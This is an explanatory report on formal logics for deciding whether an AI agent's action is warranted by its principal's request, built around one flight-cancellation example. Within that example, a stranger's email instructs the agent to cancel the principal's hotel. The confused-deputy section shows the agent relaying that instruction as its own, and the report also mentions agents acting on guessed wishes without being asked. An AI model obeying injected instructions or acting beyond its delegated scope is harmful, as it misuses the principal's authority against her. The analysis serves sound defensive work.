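# Logics of evidence and justification for judging whether an AI agent's action is warranted by a request

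## When a request warrants an action: the question, the basic logic and one example

An AI agent is a program that acts for a person or organization, called its principal. It might book, buy, send or cancel things, and it does much of this because the principal asked. Logicians can formally study whether the principal's request warrants a particular action. Epistemic logic describes what an agent knows, justification logic attaches a reason to each statement, deontic logic deals with obligation, and theories of argumentation determine which arguments survive objection. Most of these theories were developed before AI agents could take such actions, and some are poorly suited to this question.

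A small example illustrates most of the difficulties. Ana tells her agent, "Cancel my Lisbon flight." The agent searches her bookings, and the search reports two matches but displays only one reservation, B1. Ana's employer requires approval for cancellations costing over 200 euros. In an email, a stranger tells the agent to cancel the hotel too.

| Letter | Statement |
|---|---|
| R | Ana made the request. |
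| U | B1 is the only reservation that fits. |
| G | Cancelling B1 is what Ana asked for. |
| C | The agent cancels B1. |
| D | The agent cancels the other reservation, B2. |
| F | Cancelling B1 costs over 200 euros. |
| H | The agent cancels the hotel. |

Ana's words warrant C only if five conditions hold, which the next section defines. The request must come from Ana or someone else entitled to make it (source). Cancelling B1 must be what she asked for (scope), and no other flight can fit her description equally well (facts). Either the employer's rule doesn't apply, or the approval it requires has been given (defeat). Finally, the agent must cancel because she asked, not for some other reason (basis).

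### Propositions, derivations and possible worlds

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. Ana's sentence is not one, since an order is neither, which is why R is the statement that she gave the order. An implication, X → Y, is false only when X is true and Y is false. The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". A derivation is a list of lines in which each line is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule:

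1. R (premise)
2. U (premise)
3. (R ∧ U) → G (premise)
4. R ∧ U (from 1 and 2)
5. G (from 3 and 4)

The derivation is valid, but it doesn't support its own premises, and with two matches on the screen, U is the premise in doubt. The derivation also stops at G, which only states what Ana asked for. All five lines would still be true if the agent never acted. Getting from G to a reason for C requires another premise, and much of the later work is about finding one that holds up.

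To represent the doubt about U, logicians use possible worlds: the different ways things could be, as far as the propositions under discussion go. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) the illustration is Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see, and who has no idea whether there is also a silent dog. Ana's case has the same shape. With two propositions in play, R and U, there are four worlds:

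| World | R | U |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true |
| w2 | true | false |
| w3 | false | true |
| w4 | false | false |

Suppose for the moment that B2 is a seat Ana booked for a colleague, which makes w1 the actual world. The agent has her message on record, so it can tell w1 and w2 apart from w3 and w4. It has not yet opened B2, so it cannot tell w1 from w2.

The box operator, □, turns this into a definition of knowledge. □X ("the agent knows X") is true at a world when X is true at every world the agent cannot tell apart from it. Many authors write K instead of □. The idea comes from Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. In *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, Rendsvig, Symons and Wang (2023) quote his later remark that most of epistemic logic needs only a division between scenarios that are compatible with what one knows and scenarios that are not.

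At w1, then, □R is true. U is also true, but □U is false because the agent can't yet rule out w2. □¬□U is true as well: the agent knows that it does not know U, which is a decent reason to look further or ask Ana. Once the agent opens B2 and reads the colleague's name, it can rule out w2, and □U becomes true.

Two principles about the box will matter later. Logicians call the first K. It is □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y), which means that an agent that knows an implication and knows its first half also knows its second half. The second, T, is □X → X, which means that whatever an agent knows is true. If B2 were a second Lisbon flight of Ana's own, U would be false, so no amount of evidence could give the agent □U. The agent could only believe U, and logicians represent belief with a weaker operator that lacks T.

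Another limit of the model is that it contains only R and U. Standard epistemic logic assumes that the list of propositions is complete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, so if a modeller forgets the employer's rule, the model cannot represent the question of cost. The modeller has to think of adding F, which doubles the four worlds to eight.

### Knowing that, without knowing why

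Suppose □U is true for three agents. The first opened B2 and read the colleague's name. The second asked Ana, who said she has only one Lisbon booking. The third ignored match counts because its programmer told it to, and it happened to be right. The only world left in each agent's model is w1, so the three models are identical. Nothing in the model or the formula distinguishes the agent that checked from the one that guessed right.

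The lucky agent seems not to know U, because its information never excluded w2. But the modeller has to make that judgement before the logic starts, when deciding which worlds the agent can tell apart, and the finished model doesn't record the grounds. Plato defined knowledge as justified true belief. Epistemic logic represents truth and belief but not justification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011). For Hintikka, X is known if it holds in *all* the situations one cannot rule out. The entry contrasts this with ordinary people, who, when asked how they know that Lincoln was tall, mention *some* reason, such as a photograph. Justification logic therefore replaces □U with t:U, which reads "t is a justification for U".

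The missing reason matters when evidence turns out to be unreliable. If the airline admits that its site has been showing the wrong passenger names, the agent that read the name on B2 loses its ground for U, but the agent that asked Ana does not. We can't infer this difference from □U.

One repair is to keep the box and add an operator beside it. *A Logic of Knowing Why* (Xu, Wang and Studer, 2016) uses Ky for "knows why", so □U ∧ ¬Ky U means that the agent knows U but does not know why. Its example is someone who knows that Fermat's last theorem is true but has no idea why. For Ky X to hold, X must be true in every world the agent cannot rule out, and the same explanation must account for it in all of them, so knowing that there is *some* explanation is not enough.

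A case for cancelling B1 needs a slightly different "why", however. Ky concerns the reason U is true, which is that Ana bought herself only one ticket to Lisbon. The case has to record the reason the agent *accepts* U, which is that it opened B2 and read a name. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a flagpole. The length of the shadow can justify a belief about the pole's height, but it doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

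### Knowing too much

The box also has the opposite fault, in that it credits agents with knowledge they have never worked out. Suppose the fare conditions state that whoever cancels B1 loses a fare of 170 euros and pays a fee of 45. Call that statement X. The total is 215 euros, so X implies F. If arithmetic counts as part of the logic, the rest is mechanical:

1. □X (the agent knows the fare and the fee)
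2. X → F (a theorem)
3. □(X → F) (by the rule that the agent knows every theorem)
4. □(X → F) → (□X → □F) (principle K)
5. □F (from 3, 4 and 1)

The agent never added 170 and 45. F is true in every world where X is true, so an agent that has ruled out every world without X has automatically ruled out every world without F. This hardly matters for one small sum. The problem, known as logical omniscience, is that the same five lines work for any consequence of anything the agent knows, however remote.

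Hintikka recognized the problem of logical omniscience in 1962, conceding that "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". He responded by reinterpreting the formalism. On his new reading, someone who knows p and denies a distant consequence of it holds a position that argument could overturn, but is not irrational. In the 1970s he tried allowing "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that the agent lacks the resources to notice. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both responses fail.

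In awareness logic, a more modest proposal, the box stands for *implicit* knowledge, and knowledge is *explicit* only if the agent is also aware of the fact in question. This distinction is useful for judging warrant because it lets an auditor ask separately whether the agent could have found out that the employer's rule applied (implicit knowledge) and whether it took the rule into account (explicit knowledge). An agent that held both figures but never added them would lack explicit knowledge of F, even though □F was true.

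### Reasons to believe, reasons to act, and what caused the act

The reasons so far have been reasons to believe something, such as the colleague's name on B2, which is a reason to *believe* U. Ana's request is a reason to *do* C. The two kinds of reason are easy to confuse. If the refund window closes in ten minutes, that is a reason to cancel quickly, but it is not evidence that B1 is the right flight. More generally, Whiting (2013), in *Reasons for Belief, Reasons for Action, the Aim of Belief*, argues that people take something as a reason for believing a claim only if it seems to them to be evidence for that claim.

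A reason to act can be defeated by another reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. What one ought to do depends on whether either reason defeats the other. Similarly, Ana's request is a reason to cancel, and if F is true, the employer's rule is a reason not to cancel without approval. Philosophers disagree about whether a fact counts when the agent could not have known it. If the airline hid the fee, some would say that the agent still ought not to cancel without approval. Others would say that what the agent ought to do depends only on what is within its view. A third group accepts both verdicts and says that they answer different questions.

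A reason in favour of an act may also play no part in why it was done. The same entry gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it but was not her reason. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, note that in ethics an explanation gives the reasons why something happened and a justification gives the reasons why it is good that it happened, whereas AI researchers commonly treat a justification as one type of explanation. The terms are used here in the ethicists' sense. If the agent cancels the hotel, the stranger's email explains H but does not justify it. If the agent cancels B1 because the stranger's email mentioned Lisbon, Ana's request justifies C but, as with the Chancellor's tax and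 child obesity, does not explain it.

### Conclusions that can be taken back

The derivation of G is also monotonic, as is all classical logic, which means that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. This property suits mathematics better than bookings. In defeasible reasoning, the reasoner may take a conclusion back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the stock example of Tweety, a bird that presumably flies, until one learns that Tweety is a penguin. A consideration that removes or outweighs the support for a conclusion is called a defeater. In John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a wall looks grey, which makes it reasonable to conclude that it is grey, and the dim lighting is the defeater.

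The agent's inference from "the search displays one reservation" to U is plainly of this sort. The count of two matches is a reason to withdraw it, but a monotonic logic does not allow that. The problem gets worse if the agent keeps U and then adds ¬U after finding that B2 is also Ana's. From U it can derive U ∨ H, since "or" needs only one true side. From U ∨ H and ¬U it can derive H. The agent now has a formally valid proof that it cancels the hotel, and it could prove anything else the same way.

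An agent can retract a conclusion without learning anything new. The count of two was on the screen from the start, so an agent that first accepts U and then notices the count is correcting how it handled information it already had. An agent that later learns the employer has an approval rule is instead responding to new information. Logicians have built systems for both kinds of retraction, and Straßer (2025), in *Nonmonotonic Logic*, sorts the main methods into formal argumentation, consistent accumulation and semantic methods.

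### The order of the task

Building a case for C goes in this order:

1. Settle what the request gives. Decide what kind of reason, if any, "Cancel my Lisbon flight" creates.
2. Establish who asked. This is R, along with the question of whether the stranger's email counts for anything.
3. Attach the evidence. Tie U to the records that support it, set the count of two against them, and check what the phrase "my Lisbon flight" takes for granted.
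4. Derive the reason to act, so that the obligation to cancel B1 carries its reason with it.
5. Resolve conflicts, above all the one between Ana's request and the approval rule if F is true.
6. Answer objections to the case as a whole.
7. Extract and check the result: get the formal statements out of the words Ana really used, and test the finished case before the agent cancels anything. A working agent would have to do the extracting first. It comes late here because nobody can tell what to extract from a sentence until the earlier steps have fixed what a complete case contains.

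## Deciding what kind of reason a request gives

The step from G (cancelling B1 is what Ana asked for) to a reason to cancel still needs a premise, and which premise it needs depends on what Ana does when she asks. She might be telling the agent about her wishes. She might be triggering a reason the agent already had, as someone who steps into the road gives drivers a reason to brake. Or she might be creating a new reason by asking. Philosophers have defended versions of all three answers, though they were writing about people, not programs.

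### Three ways to give someone a reason

In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, David Enoch describes someone who has decided to tell a colleague exactly what he thinks of him. A friend points out that the scene would harm the atmosphere in the department. The friend gives him a reason to keep quiet only by pointing to one he already had, which Enoch calls purely epistemic reason-giving. When a grocer raises the price of milk, by contrast, she gives her customers a new reason to buy less of it, but only by triggering the general reason they already had to save money.

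Enoch then imagines that he is writing a mediocre paper on a topic that doesn't interest you. You have no reason to read the draft until he asks you to. By asking, he seems to do more than report a fact or change a price, and he calls this robust reason-giving.

It is not obvious that anyone can do this. Before Enoch opened his mouth, it was already true that if he asked, you would have a reason to read the draft. Perhaps, then, his asking only triggers something, as the price of milk did. The conditional has two readings, though:

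- Wide scope: you have a reason to (read the draft if he asks).
- Narrow scope: if he asks, you have a reason to read the draft.

Only the wide reading describes a reason you had beforehand, and the narrow one can be true without such a reason. Still, something must explain why a request gives you a reason when an announcement that the draft is really cool does not. Following the philosopher Mark Schroeder, Enoch considers two explanations. You may have had a standing reason to do what a colleague asks, within limits. Or having the reason may consist in having been asked, much as some theologians hold that an obligation consists in God's having commanded something. Enoch can't believe the second explanation of anyone's requests. He concludes that robust reason-giving is a special case of triggering, though he admits he has no proof that these are the only two explanations.

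What makes the case special is a set of intentions:

1. The asker intends to give the other person a reason to do something, and communicates this intention.
2. The asker intends the other person to recognize it.
3. The asker intends the reason to depend, in an appropriate way, on that recognition.

The grocer needs none of these. Suppose you read the draft only to please the department chair, who overheard the request. You did what Enoch asked, but the request did not work as he meant it to.

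Enoch holds that a request succeeds only if the right normative background accompanies the requester's intentions. This background is roughly a standing reason to do what the requester intends you to have a reason to do. Suppose a brutal dictator's young son orders you to do something, and his father will hurt innocent people if you refuse. You have a strong reason to obey, and the boy meant to give you one. But it comes from your standing reason to prevent disasters. You have no general reason to do as the boy says, so his order doesn't meet Enoch's condition.

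### Does asking only reveal a reason?

In *What Makes Requests Normative?*, Weltman (2022) argues that requests do not themselves explain why we have reason to do what is asked. When a woman at dinner asks for the salt, her neighbour learns that she wants it, and her wanting it is his reason to pass it. He would have had the same reason if he had found out some other way.

Weltman concedes that almost nobody likes this view, known as the epistemic account, but it is simpler than its rivals because it relies only on something everyone in the debate already accepts, that requests carry information. You can also learn a lot from a request. If your spouse asks you to collect a child from school, you learn that your spouse is busy or tired. If an acquaintance asks the same favour, you learn that something has come up, perhaps an emergency, and your reason to help may be much stronger.

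Insincere requests seem to support Weltman's view. Suppose a man asks Val for a book only because someone has offered him five dollars to ask. He doesn't want the book or care whether Val has a reason to pass it. On Enoch's analysis, this is not a genuine request because the man lacks the necessary intentions. Yet if Val doesn't know about the money, handing over the book is reasonable. Weltman explains this by separating objective reasons, which apply to people whether or not they know of them, from subjective reasons, which depend on what people believe. The man's words give Val a subjective reason but don't change Val's objective reasons. If Val had overheard the offer, his words wouldn't add a subjective reason either.

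Weltman quotes a counter-argument from Enoch's *Giving Practical Reasons*: when you discover that a request was insincere, you conclude that you have no reason to comply. Weltman agrees, and explains that you have found out the speaker never wanted what they asked for. But Enoch could also accept that Val has a subjective reason, since Val reasonably believes that the request is genuine, so insincere requests don't favor either view.

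A request that conveys nothing new is a better test. Lewis (2018), in *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests*, describes Sioned, who is running for election and wants her friend Ffion to manage the campaign. Everybody knows this, including Ffion, but the job would be a heavy burden on her and she has not offered. Eventually Sioned asks. Lewis's intuition is that the request itself changes Ffion's situation.

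Weltman answers objections of this kind with the example of a dirty litter box. Everyone in the house knows that it needs cleaning, whose turn it is and that the job is a day late. A request to clean it still gives new information, because it shows that the speaker minds enough to think asking is acceptable. The same reply fits Sioned's case rather well. She had held back partly out of pride and partly to spare her friend, so when she asks, Ffion learns that these concerns no longer stop her. Only a mind-reader would learn nothing from being asked, and Weltman accepts that asking one would add no reason.

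Weltman also tries to isolate the act of asking itself. A party host announces that for one evening her requests and her wishes will convey the same thing about what she wants. She then *requests* the carrot on your left and *wishes* for the one on your right. You are right-handed and have time to pass only one. Weltman thinks you should pass the one on the right, because the request adds nothing to outweigh the convenience. He admits that he has no further argument for this, and the example gives someone who would pass the left one no reason to change their mind.

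The most serious problem for the epistemic account is that some acts are permissible only when requested. If you know that a friend wants to eat healthily and plans to ask you to intervene whenever he orders chips, you still overstep if you intervene before he asks, however good your information is. Weltman replies that such acts require consent, which a request usually includes but which people can also give separately. If a woman tells her neighbour that he may pick her lemons, and he later hears that she wants them picked, he needn't wait for a request. This seems right, but it reintroduces a power to change what others may do by speaking, and attributes it to consent rather than to requests.

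### Does asking create a reason?

Lewis thinks that requests do create reasons, and that Enoch has missed what is distinctive about them, namely that granting them is up to the other person. On Enoch's account, once the standing reason and the request are both in place, you simply have a reason, and Lewis can't see where the discretion enters. It doesn't help to add that other reasons may outweigh it. What needs explaining is how someone with no authority over you can give you a reason of this optional kind. Lewis therefore builds a second condition into the standing reason:

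Person A has a reason to do X if B asks A to do X and A places sufficient discretionary value in B.

Discretionary value covers attitudes such as affection, admiration and pity, which nobody can demand of you. If you hold no such attitude towards a contemptible person, that person's request creates no reason, though you may still learn something from it.

That result fits poorly with requests between strangers. Mossé, in *How Requests Create Reasons*, points out that a stranger who asks you for directions, or asks you to take a photo, seems to give you a reason even though you have no particular relationship. Lewis discusses an example with strangers, in which Carrie knocks on Anita's door and asks to come in without explaining why. On his account, Carrie is appealing to Anita to start caring about her. It seems implausible that someone who asks where the nearest station is makes the same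 appeal.

Mossé's own proposal starts from imperfect duties, which leave people free to decide when and how to fulfil them. Everyone has some duty to help strangers, but they don't have to help every stranger lost in the subway, so it is easy to keep putting it off. A request makes that harder, because you now need a reason for refusing *this* person. On this view, requests create reasons by making such duties specific, so a request to commit murder creates no reason because there is no duty for it to make specific.

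Another critic, Ezequiel Monti, objects to the basis of the triggering account, arguing that it cannot properly separate requests from threats. Enoch's earlier analysis does distinguish them. A threat fully succeeds if you treat it merely as a warning and hand over your wallet, but a request does not fully succeed if you treat it merely as an incentive, as in the department chair example.

But suppose a gunman will shoot unless you hand over your phone *because he told you to*. He has all three of Enoch's intentions. Your standing reason to stay alive now also gives you a reason to do what he intends you to have a reason to do, so he appears to meet the normative condition too. Enoch could reply that this is the wrong kind of standing reason, as it was with the dictator's son, or that your reason does not depend on the gunman's intention in the "appropriate" way. That second reply depends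 mostly on what "appropriate" means, and Weltman reports Monti's complaint that Enoch never says how to tell ordinary causal chains from deviant ones.

Monti proposes instead that people give reasons directly, without relying on a standing reason. This avoids the gunman problem, since a request no longer works by triggering a standing reason. It will not satisfy anyone who, like Enoch, wants to know why only some people's words can give reasons.

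### Three candidates for the missing premise

Write Reason(C) for "the agent has a reason to cancel B1", and W for "Ana wants B1 cancelled". On the epistemic account, the model needs a premise about Ana's wishes, and the route from G runs through it:

1. G → W (normally, since people usually want what they ask for)
2. W → Reason(C)

On Enoch's account, the missing premise is the narrow reading, G → Reason(C). The wide reading, Reason(G → C), explains why the narrow one is true but cannot replace it. An agent could satisfy Reason(G → C) by blocking Ana's messages and making sure she never asks, because G → C is true whenever G is false. Reason(G → C) and G together also do not yield Reason(C) if "Reason" behaves like the box, because principle K gives only Reason(G) → Reason(C), and nobody has supplied a reason for G.

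If asking creates a reason, as Lewis and Monti hold, the modeller can add a justification term, r, for that reason when Ana makes her request. On Lewis's account, r appears only when both of his conditions hold, while Monti's account doesn't require a standing reason beforehand.

The three models agree when Ana asks once and means it. They differ elsewhere:

| Case | Premise about wishes | Conditional | Reason term |
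|---|---|---|---|
| Ana wants B1 cancelled but never asks | There is a reason | No reason | No term |
| Ana asks but doesn't mean it | Only an apparent reason | A reason, unless the conditional also requires her to mean it | A term, unless creating one requires her to mean it |
| Ana asks twice | One reason | One reason | Two terms, unless the modeller merges them |

The epistemic account is dangerous when Ana never asks. On that account, an agent that read "must get rid of that Lisbon flight" in her diary would have the same reason to cancel as if she had asked. Weltman's reply about consent fixes this by adding a separate premise that Ana has permitted the cancellation. Without that premise, an agent built on the epistemic account acts on guesses about what people want.

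Repeated requests are a smaller problem. Mossé cites Micha Gläser's observation that two identical requests in a row do not create two reasons. If Ana repeats her request out of impatience, a model that makes a new term for every message would wrongly count the repeat as extra support.

Naming the reason still helps here, as it did with the evidence for U. If Ana and her employer both ask for the cancellation, and the employer's message turns out to be a forgery, the modeller can delete the term for the employer's request and keep the term for Ana's. A term can name a reason that Ana's words triggered as well as one they created, so the modeller can use terms this way without believing that requests create reasons out of nothing.

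### Request, command and permission

Under Lewis's condition about valuing the asker, Ana's asking creates no reason if her agent values nobody. But her sentence may not be a request in Lewis's sense.

Lewis classifies acts of reason-giving by whether they create the reason and whether the reason is obligatory. A command creates an obligatory reason, and a request creates an optional one. A demand presses someone to meet an obligation they already had. Polite wording doesn't reliably show which of these a speaker is making. In one of Lewis's examples, a kindly bus mechanic says "please" when asking her apprentice to change the oils on a bus, and the apprentice would badly misunderstand her if he took this as optional.

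Ana's agent exists to act for her, so "Cancel my Lisbon flight" is closer to the mechanic's instruction than to Sioned's plea. Mossé distinguishes a narrow sense of "request", which excludes commands, from a wide sense, which covers anything one could describe as asking. Ana makes a request in the wide sense, the one used here.

Commands need more justification than requests do. Enoch (2014), in *Authority and reason-giving*, extends his account to authority. Edmundson, in *Because I Said So*, quotes his thesis that legitimate authority is "the power to robustly give duties", and comments that it is easy to give reasons but hard to give duties. Almost any request triggers some weak reason, if only because granting it would please the asker. A duty is harder to create because people who fail in one do wrong. On Joseph Raz's influential view, a duty also gives people a reason to disregard some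 of the reasons against it (an exclusionary reason).

Owens, in *What is the problem with authority*, separates the question of what gives a speaker authority to command from the question of what makes a particular use of that authority binding. Ana may have the right to instruct her agent about her travel, but a particular instruction may not bind the agent, for example because it breaks her employer's rules.

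A permission makes an act allowable without giving anyone a reason to do it. "You can cancel the Lisbon flight if you like" would leave the agent free to do nothing. When Ana tells the agent to cancel, she normally also gives permission, but only as far as it is hers to give. If the cancellation costs over 200 euros, the agent needs a second permission, the employer's approval, which Ana cannot give however much she insists. A model with only one kind of premise for "Ana said so" would not distinguish the reason she gives from the permission she gives.

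### The five conditions of warrant

Every view above allows someone to make a request that fails to justify the act, and the failures fall into a few types. The following checklist is this reference's own summary of them, and none of these philosophers proposes it. A request warrants an action when all five conditions hold:

1. Source: the request came from someone entitled to make it. Enoch notes that a complete stranger might ask you to read her draft and give you no reason to do so. Peter (2015), in *Second-personal Reason-giving*, describes Stephen Darwall's stronger view, on which a claim such as "get off my foot" gives a reason only because both people accept the speaker's authority to make it. The email about the hotel fails this condition.
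2. Scope: the action is what the person asked for. A request gives a reason for a particular act, and the permission that comes with it extends no further. Cancelling the hotel falls outside Ana's request even if she would be glad to be rid of it.
3. Facts: the assumptions behind the request hold, or someone has settled them. Mossé gives the example of a neighbour who wrongly believes that you borrowed their ladder, and asks you to help move a heavy table in return. Ana's words assume that exactly one reservation fits (a presupposition), and the search reported two matches.
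4. Defeat: no stronger or cancelling reason applies. As Weltman observes, a request for help with lifting something gives you a reason only if you have no other duties to attend to and there is nothing immoral about lifting it. For Ana's agent, the employer's approval rule is the obvious candidate.
5. Basis: the agent acts because of the request.

Basis is the most disputable of the five. It comes from Enoch's case of the department chair, and Edmundson thinks Enoch makes too much of such cases. People who ask for things seldom care why the other person complies, and many would rather the request were not the reason, because they would then owe less in return. People also can't easily choose which of their reasons to act on. Edmundson compares this to an experiment in which psychologists told subjects not to think of a white bear, and most could not stop thinking of one.

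This is a good objection to Enoch's claim about what askers intend. Ana probably doesn't care why B1 disappears from her bookings, as long as it does. But someone checking the agent's conduct wants to know whether her request led to the cancellation. An agent that acted on the stranger's email might well have cancelled B1 even if Ana had never written. Basis does not require the request to be the agent's only reason, and Enoch also allows other reasons. An agent that cancels because Ana asked, and also because the refund window is about to close, still meets the condition.

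## Recording who asked and whose authority counts

Ana's message and the stranger's email both reach the agent as text containing an instruction. A formal case that treats them differently has to record who gave each instruction and what that person may authorize. Computer security has a notation for this, because a file server must make similar checks when someone tells it to delete a file. It must establish who is asking (authentication) and then whether that person may delete the file (authorization, or access control).

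### "Says", "controls" and "speaks for"

Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, set out the notation in 1993. It has three main expressions:

- A says X: the party A makes the statement X.
- A controls X: short for (A says X) → X. Whoever writes this into a policy trusts A on X.
- A speaks for B: if A says something, B says it too.

Abadi and colleagues call any party a principal, whether it is a person, a machine, a cryptographic key or a group. This is a broader meaning than the word has had so far in this report.

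X has to be a proposition, not an order, so read it here as "this action is authorized". Write Ok(C) for "cancelling B1 is authorized". Plain C won't do, because C states that the agent cancels B1, so "Ana controls C" would mean that B1 is gone as soon as she speaks. Her request then authorizes the cancellation in four lines:

1. Ana says Ok(C) (premise)
2. Ana controls Ok(C) (premise)
3. (Ana says Ok(C)) → Ok(C) (from 2, by definition)
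4. Ok(C) (from 1 and 3)

The agent only receives text from Ana's chat account, so deriving the first line requires two further premises: the account says Ok(C), and the account speaks for Ana. If someone has picked up her unlocked phone, the second premise is false, and the logic provides no way to detect this. Abadi and colleagues also leave timestamps out of the logic, so a replayed message from last year would produce the same line.

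Ana did not mention B1 either. She said something closer to U → Ok(C), which means that cancelling B1 is authorized if it is the only reservation that fits. If the policy lets the agent trust her on that conditional, the agent still has to establish U before it can conclude Ok(C).

For the hotel, the agent has only the premise that the stranger says Ok(H). No premise gives the stranger control over Ok(H), so the agent cannot derive Ok(H). "Says" works much like the box of epistemic logic, with a separate box for each party. It obeys principle K, and every party says every theorem. But it lacks T, so someone can say X when X is false.

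Garg and Pfenning prove a stronger result in *Non-Interference in Constructive Authorization Logic*. If neither the policy nor the conclusion mentions a certain party, and the policy contains no rule about all parties, then adding that party's statements to the premises doesn't change whether the conclusion follows. The agent could therefore leave the stranger's email out of its premises when checking such a conclusion. The theorem no longer applies if the policy has a rule such as "anyone on the hotel's guest list may cancel the room", since the stranger might be on the list.

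### When the agent repeats the email

The theorem covers what follows from the stranger's words, but it gives no protection if the agent repeats those words as its own. Suppose Ana has told the agent to act for her in everything, which the modeller writes as "Agent speaks for Ana". The agent reads the email, mistakes the instruction for part of its task and tells the hotel to cancel:

1. Agent says Ok(H) (premise)
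2. Agent speaks for Ana (premise)
3. Ana says Ok(H) (from 1 and 2)
4. Ana controls Ok(H) (premise, since the booking is hers)
5. Ok(H) (from 3 and 4)

The derivation is valid, and the stranger doesn't appear in it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program responds to a request by using authority that did not come with it.

The 1993 logic can record that the instruction came from the stranger, because it lets an agent quote someone. The premise then becomes "Agent says (Stranger says Ok(H))". The only conclusion about Ana is that she says the stranger says Ok(H), which authorizes nothing. But this works only if the agent keeps track of whose instruction it is passing on, which it failed to do in this example.

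Restricting the delegation is safer. Abadi (2006), in *Access Control in a Core Calculus of Dependency*, defines "A speaks for B" as ∀X (A says X → B says X), where ∀X means "for every statement X", and then adds a condition. With L(X) for "X concerns cancelling a Lisbon flight", Ana's delegation becomes:

∀X ((L(X) ∧ Agent says X) → Ana says X)

Ok(H) doesn't satisfy L, so line 3 no longer follows. Fredrikson restricts delegation similarly in lecture notes for a security course. An administrator lets people who can open a room admit others to it, but this gives them no power over other rooms or anything else the administrator controls.

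The service receiving a request can also set limits. Abadi and colleagues treat "Agent for Ana" as a separate party from Ana, so a hotel can accept cancellations from her and refuse them from her agent. Similarly, a file server might refuse to let a workstation it knows to be malicious read the files of a user who has innocently logged on to it.

How much a restriction helps depends on L. If L covers every Lisbon flight in Ana's account, the agent can authorize D (cancelling B2) as easily as C. If L covers only B1, someone has already decided, outside the logic, which flight she meant. Restricted delegation therefore captures only part of the scope condition, because it rules out the hotel but doesn't determine which of the two reservations Ana meant.

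### Which rules for "says" are safe?

The 1993 logic has few rules for "says". In a set of slides, Abadi, in *Calculi for Access Control*, considers the alternatives. One could have even fewer, and treat "says" as a bare record of what someone uttered. Or one could add rules, and two candidates are tempting:

- Hand-off: (A says (B speaks for A)) → (B speaks for A)
- Truths are said by all: X → (A says X)

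Hand-off lets Ana appoint an agent just by saying so. Abadi and colleagues declined to make it a general axiom because a party can be a group, and any member could then add others. For example, an employee who speaks for the travel department could make a personal AI agent speak for it too.

The new rule, that everyone says everything true, lets the agent combine facts with people's statements, though it sounds odd. Suppose Ana says (U → Ok(C)) and the agent has established U. Then Ana says U by the new rule, and principle K gives "Ana says Ok(C)".

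In classical logic the rule has an alarming consequence, known as escalation:

(A says X) → (X ∨ (A says false))

The proof goes by cases. Suppose A says X. Either X is true or ¬X is true. If X is true, the right-hand side holds. If ¬X is true, then A says ¬X by the new rule. A has then said both X and ¬X, and a party that says a contradiction says everything.

Suppose Ana remarks that B1 is the only flight that fits (Ana says U). Because she controls Ok(H), U ∨ Ok(H) follows from the remark alone. The policy then has the unwanted consequence that either she is right about her flights or she has authorized the cancellation of her hotel.

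Garg and Pfenning avoid escalation by using constructive logic, in which a proof of "X or Y" must contain a proof of X or a proof of Y. A proof that Ana says U generally provides neither a proof of U nor a proof that she says everything else, so escalation doesn't follow. Abadi's 2006 paper reaches a similar logic from a programming calculus for tracking which results depend on which inputs. Both tempting rules are theorems there, and constructive reasoning again blocks the unwanted conclusions.

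This doesn't remove the danger completely. Suppose the agent opens B2, finds that it is another of Ana's flights, and adds ¬U to its premises. Ana says U, and by the rule she also says ¬U, so she says every statement, including Ok(H). This argument no longer needs cases, and each step is valid in constructive logic too.

Garg and Pfenning advise against using negation in policies at all, though for another reason. Proving that something does not hold can require searching every site in a system, and missing one may lead the system to grant access by mistake. An agent that followed their advice could not write ¬U as a premise, so this derivation would fail as well.

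Their advice also affects the employer's approval rule. If the policy reads "if ¬F, then Ana controls Ok(C)", an agent that never opened the fare conditions may assume ¬F. A safer policy requires positive evidence that the cancellation costs 200 euros or less. Above that amount, the modeller can require a joint signature, (Ana ∧ Employer) controls Ok(C), which takes effect only if both say Ok(C). If the policy still contains "Ana controls Ok(C)" without conditions, the modeller has to change that rule, because the logic is monotonic and adding the joint requirement would otherwise have no effect.

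With the extra rules, the formulas no longer show who asked. Abadi explains that in the 2006 logic "A says X" means that the program guarding the resource can conclude X by combining what it already accepts with what A contributes, whether or not A uttered X. If the employer alone authorizes the cancellation, Ok(C) is true, and so "Ana says Ok(C)" is true even if she wrote nothing. The logic also loses the order of quotation, since "A says (B says X)" and "B says (A says X)" are equivalent. An auditor therefore can't recover R (Ana made the request) from these formulas, and the modeller should record it separately.

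### Making the requester supply the proof

*Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (Gheorghiu, 2026) describes the 1993 logic as granting a request if and only if a formal proof derives it from the policy. Finding that proof can be hard. Abadi and colleagues report that no algorithm can decide every question in their calculus of parties, and that even a fairly general version of the access problem takes exponential time. They get a practical algorithm by restricting what a policy can contain.

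In proof-carrying authorization, the requester must find a complete proof that the request is authorized and send it to the service, which checks each line with a small trusted program. Digital signatures support the premises about who said what. In Abadi's 2006 version, the proof is itself a program, so the checker can be an ordinary type checker, which tests whether a program's parts fit together.

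Ana's agent might send the airline her signed request, her signed and restricted delegation, and a derivation of Ok(C). The airline would supply the premise that Ana controls Ok(C). It wouldn't need to trust the agent's reasoning. A language model could write the derivation, and the airline would refuse the request if the derivation contained a mistake.

Abadi's slides describe Grey, a system that researchers installed in part of Carnegie Mellon University to open doors by phone. Jon wants to enter room D208, and the door requires a proof that Mike says to open it. Jon's phone can't complete the proof, so it sends a request to Mike's phone, which lists several statements that would complete it. One makes Jon speak for Mike's students, and another delegates only the opening of D208. Either would open the door, but the first would also let Jon do whatever else the students are allowed to do.

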